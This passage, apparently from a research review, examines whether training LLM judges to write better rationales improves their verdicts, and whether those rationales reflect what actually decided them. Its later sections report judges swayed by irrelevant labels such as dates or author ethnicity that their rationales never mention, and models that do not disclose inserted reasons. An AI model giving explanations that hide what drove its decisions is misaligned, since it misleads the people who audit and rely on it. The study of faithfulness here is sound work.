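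The accuracy gain is hard to interpret. The extra pairs increased the number of DPO pairs by about 60%, and Sun and colleagues don't report a run that used 3,000 additional verdict pairs instead. Some of the better rationales also came from GPT-4o. The verdict-only version drew on the same pool, so using GPT-4o doesn't by itself explain the difference. But if GPT-4o's judgements usually scored higher, the extra pairs would also have taught the judge to write like GPT-4o.

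The third problem is that the gain depends heavily on how DeCert combines its three quality scores. With an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, accuracy on RM-Bench was 43.0%, almost ten points lower and worse than with no rationale pairs. An ordinary average can rank rationales badly. For example, a rationale that scores 0.2 for soundness, 1 for coverage and 1 for decision support averages 0.73, above one that scores 0.7 on all three. The geometric mean reverses the order, with scores of 0.58 and 0.70. However, the two formulas were almost equally good at detecting deliberately damaged rationales, with rates of 86.5% and 89.5% for invented evidence. Either small ranking errors greatly harm training, or results vary a lot between runs. Repeating each run several times would help show which.

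The two base models also gained most from different training stages. On HelpSteer3, Llama's accuracy in both orders rose by 14.8 points, 8.9 of which came from SFT on judgements that other models had written. Qwen3-8B, which had written most of the pool itself, gained 0.2 points from SFT and 9.1 from DPO. This agrees with the earlier results for Con-J and self-rationalisation.

### Teaching a judge to compare rationales

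In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a judge both to compare answers and to decide which of two rationales about the same comparison is better. To build the rationale pairs, they sample eight judgements of each HelpSteer3 comparison from the model before training it. Where the verdicts disagree, they pair a rationale that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict, and label the first as better. These pairs make up about a fifth of the training examples, and the rest are comparisons of answers. The judge learns both tasks through GRPO.

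The method uses neither human rationales nor a stronger model. Qin and colleagues checked whether the new task helps more than adding data does. They trained Qwen3-4B on three datasets and tested it on RewardBench and on RMB, which covers 49 kinds of task.

| Training examples | RewardBench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,700 comparisons of answers | 84.0 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| 17,100 comparisons of answers | 85.0 | 73.2 | 79.1 |
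| 13,700 comparisons of answers and 3,400 of rationales | 85.3 | 75.3 | 80.3 |

Extra data of any kind produced 1.5 points of the 2.7-point gain, which leaves 1.2 points for the rationales. The 1.2 may be slightly too high, because Qin and colleagues appear to have chosen the mix of the two tasks using the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain.

The labels don't directly measure rationale quality either. A rationale usually reveals which answer it favours, so the judge can solve the new task by deciding which answer is better and picking the rationale that agrees. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for brief replies. One response simply agrees, and the other agrees and also asks, "How can I assist you today?" One rationale criticises the extra question as unnecessary, and another praises it as helpful engagement. The human label favours the longer response. The rationale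 that criticises the question therefore counts as the worse one in the training pairs, although many readers would find its reason sound.

ReflectRM also compares rationales when it judges. It writes eight judgements, picks the one it generated with the most confidence, and compares each of the other seven rationales with that one's. The judgements whose rationales win then vote on the verdict. This raised its average accuracy over four tests from 75.2% to 76.4%. A judge trained only on verdicts reached 73.6% with a majority vote of 15 judgements, which takes about the same amount of computation.

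Critic-RM (2025) also uses rationales that the model writes itself, in the form of critiques. Sun and colleagues list it among the methods that train for more than a correct verdict.

### When only some comparisons have human reasons

People rarely write down reasons for their preferences, so two methods try to extend a small set of human critiques to a larger set of comparisons that have only labels. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues give a correct verdict a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main arguments sufficiently match the human critique. This is more lenient than multiplying the rewards, because a correct verdict with poor reasons still earns 1. A second model learns to predict the total reward from the judge's critique, and supplies the reward where no human critique exists. The researchers keep updating this second model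 during training because the judge's critiques change as the judge learns. With human critiques for every comparison, 7B and 8B judges began to outperform verdict-only versions after about 70 training steps.

EnGRICH, a method from Li, Wang and colleagues, keeps more of the detail. One model learns from human critiques to list the key points for each comparison, and another marks each point as covered, missing or wrong in the judge's rationale. These marks determine the bonus for a correct verdict. If every sampled verdict is wrong, the judge tries again after seeing the key points and the marks for one of its failed judgements, but not the right verdict. If the new verdict is correct, the new judgement replaces the failed one.

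They also tested the earlier methods on the same base models, using 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The figures are average accuracy over seven tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues' reward | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues' reward | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Neither earlier method clearly beats verdict-only training here. Wang, Liu and colleagues' method could use only the 12,000 comparisons with human reasons, so roughly matching the verdict-only judge might be a success. However, the table has no verdict-only judge trained on the same 12,000. Wang, Wang and colleagues' method used all 60,000 comparisons, so its results are more discouraging.

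EnGRICH's gain of about three points depends on a model that writes good key points. When Li, Wang and colleagues stopped improving that model, Gemma's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below its average with verdict-only training. Gemma still gave better reasons than the more accurate version that got no reward for its rationales, so training can improve a judge's reasons without making its verdicts more accurate.

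### Effects on the models these judges train

Judges trained on their rationales have also been better, on average, at training other models. Wang, Liu and colleagues used their two 30B judges to train copies of the same model, then tested the copies on Arena Hard v2, in which a language model grades the answers. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Arena Hard v2 | Before training | Verdict-only judge | Judge also trained on reasons |
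|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 12.6 (11.0–13.9) | 19.1 (17.5–20.9) | 21.2 (19.6–23.4) |
| Creative writing | 41.1 (38.8–43.3) | 62.0 (60.3–63.6) | 69.1 (67.5–71.0) |

On hard prompts, the intervals for the two judges overlap, so the difference between them is uncertain. The seven-point gain in creative writing is much clearer. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that writing prompts often contain requirements a judge has to check, such as a word limit. But intervals like these normally reflect the choice of test prompts, not how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training.

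Lai and colleagues also trained better models on average with R-Align judges than with verdict-only judges, but the results varied by test. With 8B judges, the model trained using R-Align scored 89.2 on WildBench, which uses a language model to grade answers to realistic requests, compared with 84.3 for the model trained using the verdict-only judge. On IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the R-Align model scored 26.9, compared with 30.3 for the verdict-only model and 32.0 before either was trained. Lai and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some of the tests are small. The 2025 AIME mathematics test, where R-Align led by 5.9 points, has only 30 problems.

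Li, Wang and colleagues found gains on all three of their tests. One of these, IFEval, uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, so a model can't score well just by producing answers that another language model tends to favour. The score was 84.8 before training, 83.7 after training with a verdict-only judge and 87.1 after training with EnGRICH. The two earlier methods scored 83.6 and 84.1, again about the same as verdict-only training. The paper doesn't give uncertainty intervals for these results either.

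Li, Wang and colleagues also gave different judges' critiques to two separate models and asked them to revise their answers. EnGRICH's critiques led to the largest improvements. This is better evidence of useful rationales than the quality of a model trained on verdicts, because the models used the critiques themselves to revise their answers.

### Better reasons, or more to learn from?

A judge trained on reasons usually gets more information than a judge trained on verdicts. A label for the advertising example shows only that answer B won. The checklist also shows that answer A left out the product's name and went over the character limit, so the judge can learn what these annotators check. That knowledge could improve its verdicts even if it no longer wrote rationales.

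Rewarding rationales can also provide a training signal when rewarding verdicts alone would not. If all eight sampled verdicts are right, a verdict-only reward is the same for each, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group. If four of the rationales earn 0.5 and four earn 0.1, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.2, so the judge learns to favour the first four. DeCert similarly uses comparisons that verdict-only training has to discard. Some of the benefit of rewarding rationales could therefore come from additional training on easy comparisons, whatever the reward measures.

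These explanations predict different results in experiments that change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause of the gain | Control that would test it | Closest existing result |
|---|---|---|
| More training examples | Replace the rationale examples with the same number of ordinary ones | Qin and colleagues did this, and 1.2 of 2.7 points remained |
| Information in human reasons | Teach the judge the same reasons by SFT, then reward only its verdicts | Li, Wang and colleagues tried SFT alone, which lowered Qwen's average by 1.5 points and raised Gemma's by 2.1 |
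| A stronger model's knowledge | Use only the judge's own model to write and grade rationales | Trivedi and colleagues had the judge rate its own judgements, with poor results |
| Extra feedback when all verdicts are right | Rank the correct judgements at random, or by reasons from an unrelated comparison | None in these papers' main experiments |

The last control, random ordering, would be especially informative for DeCert because it could keep the same 3,000 comparisons and judgements. If randomly ordered pairs helped as much as pairs ordered by quality, quality wouldn't be the cause of the improvement. The poor result with an ordinary average suggests that the order matters, but a random order would be a cleaner test. Using two judgements from the same model in every pair would also rule out GPT-4o's style as an explanation.

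Li, Wang and colleagues come close to separating the effect of rationales from the effect of labels. They kept the 60,000 labels fixed and increased the number of human critiques from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Accuracy and rationale quality rose together. More labels can't explain the gains, but each extra critique adds new information as well as a better standard for the judge's rationales, so either could have raised accuracy.

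Wang, Liu and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence for a causal effect. Their judges saw the same comparisons and labels and earned similar verdict rewards in training, but then differed by six to nine points on JudgeBench. The grading model was about the size of the larger judge, so the gain probably didn't come from using a much stronger grader. R-Align is the main evidence against a simple effect, since its rationales improved greatly on HelpSteer3 but its verdicts hardly changed. Training on rationale quality seems most likely to improve verdicts when it teaches the judge to make a check it would otherwise skip, and that check decides which answer is better. If the judge already picks the right answer, or if the label depends on taste, the judge can learn to give better reasons without changing its choices.

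## Whether the rationale shows why the judge decided

Training on rationale quality can make a judge write better reasons, but they may not be the reasons that produced its verdict. A judge might correctly write that answer 1 in the soldiers problem subtracts wrongly, yet choose answer 2 for its length. It would have made the same choice even if the subtraction had been right. Reading the rationale carefully can't reveal this, because a judge that did rely on the subtraction could write the same sentence.

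Con-J's real judgement on this problem fails more visibly. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave its rationale, which praised both answers and missed the wrong subtraction, 1 out of 3 for consistency with the verdict, the lowest mark. Praise for both answers can't explain a preference for one of them, so something that Con-J didn't write down probably tipped the choice. It may have detected the arithmetic error without mentioning it, favoured the answer with the extra step, or guessed. Editing the answers could help to separate the first two possibilities:

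| Edit | If the arithmetic decided | If the extra step decided |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the subtraction in answer 1 | Con-J no longer clearly prefers answer 2 | Con-J still prefers answer 2 |
| Remove the extra step from answer 2 | Con-J still prefers answer 2 | Con-J no longer clearly prefers answer 2 |

Ye and colleagues didn't run this test, so we don't know why Con-J got the problem right.

Li and colleagues found in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* that newer judges also reach right verdicts without naming the error that should decide them. Their samples were so small that the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of good rationales runs from 11% to 78%, which makes the ranking of the judges unreliable.

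### Could preference training make this worse?

Con-J's training rewards whatever text came before a right verdict, including rationales that the model wrote to defend a verdict it got from a hint. The judge could plausibly learn to decide internally first and then write a rationale to justify its verdict.

The main reply is that Con-J writes its rationale before its verdict, so the rationale can influence the choice. When the model was given a hint about which answer to prefer, it wrote its rationale to defend that answer. But if the trained judge, without a hint, writes "answer 1 subtracts wrongly", those words may help it choose answer 2.

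The argument describes the training correctly, but its conclusion is untested. Ye and colleagues compared the accuracy of Con-J with and without hints, but did not compare faithfulness. They found that Con-J's rationales became less consistent with its verdicts during training, which only partly fits the argument. A judge that had become good at defending a choice it had already made would write more consistent rationales. The drop in consistency suggests instead that the verdicts came to depend less on the text that preceded them.

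The reply has better evidence behind it, although it comes from models answering multiple-choice questions and not from judges. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added hints to the questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. They then looked at cases where the model's written reasoning didn't mention the hint, and split the hint's influence into two parts:

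$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Here $p$ is the average probability of the hinted answer, $x$ and $x_h$ are the question without and with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ are the reasoning the model wrote in each case. The indirect effect is how much the hint changes the answer by changing the reasoning.

The same calculation would work for a judge. Suppose it chooses answer A 40% of the time. If we add the label "written by an expert" but keep the old rationale, it chooses A 50% of the time, so the direct effect is 10 points. If we instead remove the label and paste in the rationale the judge wrote when it saw the label, it chooses A 65% of the time, so the indirect effect is 25 points.

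With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma-3-4B on two of the sets, and smaller for Llama-3-8B on two. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) also found that inserting text into a model's hidden reasoning changed its answers.

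A rationale written first can influence the verdict without fully explaining it. In the invented example, the expert label led the judge to write a more favourable rationale, which helped produce the verdict. Someone reading the rationale would not know that the label mattered.

### Changing the labels on the answers

Researchers can test for hidden influences by changing something that shouldn't matter. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six general models 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They attached an invented label to each text, such as a date of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other, and then swapped the labels.

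The table shows some of the results. The shift is the difference in how often the judge chose the first text under the two arrangements of labels. A positive shift means the judge favoured the newer text, the educated author or the Black author.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
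| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |

A 71-point shift means that Claude 3 Haiku changed its choice on at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories when the dates moved, yet it never mentioned a date. In the last two rows, by contrast, Qwen and Gemma often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but it had no clear overall effect on their choices.

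The averages don't show whether Qwen mentioned the date in the same cases where the date changed its verdict, so its 57% in the fourth row may not be the honest disclosure it appears to be. Considering the date can also be reasonable for factual answers, since an answer from 1950 may be outdated, but it is harder to defend for stories.

Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the verdict first and a brief reason second, so the reason couldn't have influenced the verdict. This is the main limitation in applying their results to judges like Con-J. The results are strong evidence against trusting explanations that a judge writes after its verdict, but weaker evidence about judges that write their rationales first.

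### Does leaving something out prove that a rationale is unfaithful?

A common test counts a model's reasoning as unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning may be incomplete without being unrelated to the answer, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a large network. In their main experiments, at least 80% of the reasoning failed the test. But when they replaced the failed reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so the model had been using at least some of that text.

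They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With the professor hint, Gemma's chance of mentioning the hint at least once reached almost 90% after 16 attempts. When they hid the hint in metadata or formatting, extra attempts barely raised the small models' chance of mentioning it.

This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but it is less reassuring for people who rely on a judge, because they usually see one rationale, not 16. If the date decided the verdict and the rationale discusses only clarity, the rationale misleads them about what mattered, even if the remarks on clarity also had some effect.

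Asking the judge directly might not help either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, the researchers inserted into a model's reasoning trace a reason for omitting something it would normally include, then asked the model why it had left that out. They sorted the replies into disclosures, fabrications and evasions. Overall, the inserted reasons affected the outputs, but the models did not disclose them.

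### Fixing the evidence before the scores

One possible remedy is to make the judge commit to its evidence before it states a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used 1,000 pairs of summaries. One language model wrote both summaries in each pair, with the same meaning, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older summarising program. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

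Tapwal and colleagues compared three formats:

- **Direct:** The judge gives a verdict and then a short explanation.
- **Criteria:** The judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, but still outputs its verdict before its explanation.
- **Locked notes:** The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations as evidence and no verdict. It can't change these notes afterwards. It then uses only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and combines the scores into a verdict.

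These are the results for Gemma-2-9B. Each cell gives the number of times it chose summary 1, chose summary 2 and called a tie.

| Format | No labels | Original labels | Swapped labels | Irrelevant badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 800 / 200 / 0 | 960 / 40 / 0 |
| Criteria | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 540 / 220 / 240 |
| Locked notes | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 | 39 / 38 / 923 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

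In the first two formats, the labels clearly changed Gemma's verdicts. But the results don't show that it preferred whichever summary had the language-model label, because it still mostly chose summary 1 when that label was moved to summary 2. In the direct format, Mistral-7B chose summary 1 all 1,000 times under both label arrangements. Perhaps any label pushed these judges towards summary 1, or perhaps the swap didn't work as intended. The paper's main text treats the swapped result as resistance to misleading labels, while its appendix calls it strong anchoring.

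Another of their tests has a similar problem. The judge gave a verdict with swapped labels and then learned the original ones. The five judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts in the direct format and 5% to 22% with locked notes. But Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts even though it had always chosen summary 1 when it saw either set of labels alone. Learning that the first labels were wrong may have prompted the changes, whatever the labels were.

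Locked notes made the verdicts much more stable. Across all five judges, adding or changing labels altered the number of choices for summary 1 by at most 10 in 1,000. But the judges called at least 82% of these pairs a tie. That was usually correct, but it left little room for labels to have an effect, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method resists labels when one summary is better. The judge also sees the labels while it writes its notes, so they could still influence the notes.

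The evidence on explanations is weaker than the evidence on verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues report that when the verdict stayed the same, labels changed the explanations by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured the change by comparing vectors that represent each explanation's meaning. By their formula, a change of 0.75 means the two vectors point in largely opposite directions, which is hard to believe for two explanations of the same choice. These figures may be the result of a calculation error.

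The test with padded summaries is more plausible. Some explanations echoed the padding, for example by treating extra length as useful detail. The share that did so was 30% to 55% in the direct format, 48% to 70% with criteria and 15% to 26% with locked notes. Asking for criteria made the judges more susceptible, perhaps because padding can look like completeness. None of these results has confidence intervals.

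Even when locked notes work, they make only part of the decision visible. A reader can trace the verdict to the scores and check the scores against the notes. If a program adds up the scores, the verdict has to follow from them. But the notes don't show why the judge quoted some passages and ignored others.

### Changing a fact that matters

Sun and colleagues tested whether a judge updates its rationale when the evidence changes. They made small edits to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point about it. In the light-travel problem, for example, an edit could correct answer B's unit conversion. If the judge still criticised the conversion, its criticism would no longer be true.

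With DeCert training, the Llama judge updated its assessment of the edited point in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. It repeated the outdated claim in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. For Qwen, updates rose from 87.2% to 93.4% and outdated claims fell from 30.5% to 7.3%. Qwen's two starting figures add up to more than 100%, so some of its rationales must have included both the new fact and the old claim.

These judges had become better at describing the answers, which is useful. But as Sun and colleagues accept, this doesn't establish faithfulness, because the test checks how the rationale relates to the answers, not to the verdict. After the correction to answer B, a judge could accurately write that the conversion is right and still choose answer A for its layout.

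Recording the verdicts as well would make the test more informative:

| After the edit | The verdict changes | The verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The rationale changes | The stated reason may have mattered | The stated reason may not have been decisive |
| The rationale stays the same | Something the judge didn't mention probably changed the verdict | The judge may have missed or ignored the edit |

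A single edit still wouldn't show whether the judge's rationale is faithful. A faithful judge could keep its verdict because it had other good reasons, and an unfaithful one could change both its rationale and its verdict in response to the edit. Results from many edits would be better evidence, especially if the researchers also edited features that the rationale didn't mention, such as length.

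### What an auditor can learn from a rationale

Con-J's readable rationales can help people find some of its errors, but Ye and colleagues are too optimistic in suggesting that people can "spot any possible errors" it makes. Someone who compares a rationale with the answers can check whether its claims are true and whether they support the verdict. Either check would raise doubts about Con-J's judgement on the soldiers problem. An auditor may also catch a bad reason that the judge states openly, such as preferring a story because of its date.

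An auditor can't tell from the rationale alone whether the judge would have chosen differently without the stated reason, or whether something unstated determined the choice. A judge may favour long answers even if its rationales never mention length. To find out, the auditor has to run the judge again with the padding removed, the labels changed or the answers in the other order.

If a language model does the auditing, it helps to ask it about consequences. In Arunkumar's study of denied requests, GPT-6 Luna's ratings of the explanations' overall quality had an AUROC of 0.94 when it first judged whether acting on them would work, and 0.89 when it rated quality alone. For the soldiers problem, a similar question would be whether answer 2 would still be better if answer 1's subtraction were right. This question tests whether a reason is good enough to justify the verdict, but not whether the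 judge relied on it.

### Do rationales help people catch wrong verdicts?

The studies of trained judges offer little direct evidence on whether rationales help people find mistakes. Trivedi and colleagues asked people only which rationales they preferred. Ye and colleagues leave the design of a system for people to work with Con-J to future research.

The closest evidence comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its estimated probabilities or an explanation written by an expert or a language model.

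| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people who saw these explanations did better than the AI alone, while people who saw only its answer did worse. Even with the explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

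Results with an LLM judge could be quite different from results on LSAT questions, which have one correct option and explanations that a reader can often check against a short passage. A judge may be comparing two long answers with no single right choice, and the reader may not know the subject.

A specific rationale may help a reader check a judgement more than a faithful one does. If a judge wrongly prefers answer 1 and writes that 2,000 − 1,050 is 1,400, the reader can spot the mistake immediately, even if the judge chose answer 1 for its closing sentence. If the judge writes only that answer 1 is "straightforward and accurate", the reader has to work through the problem to find the mistake.
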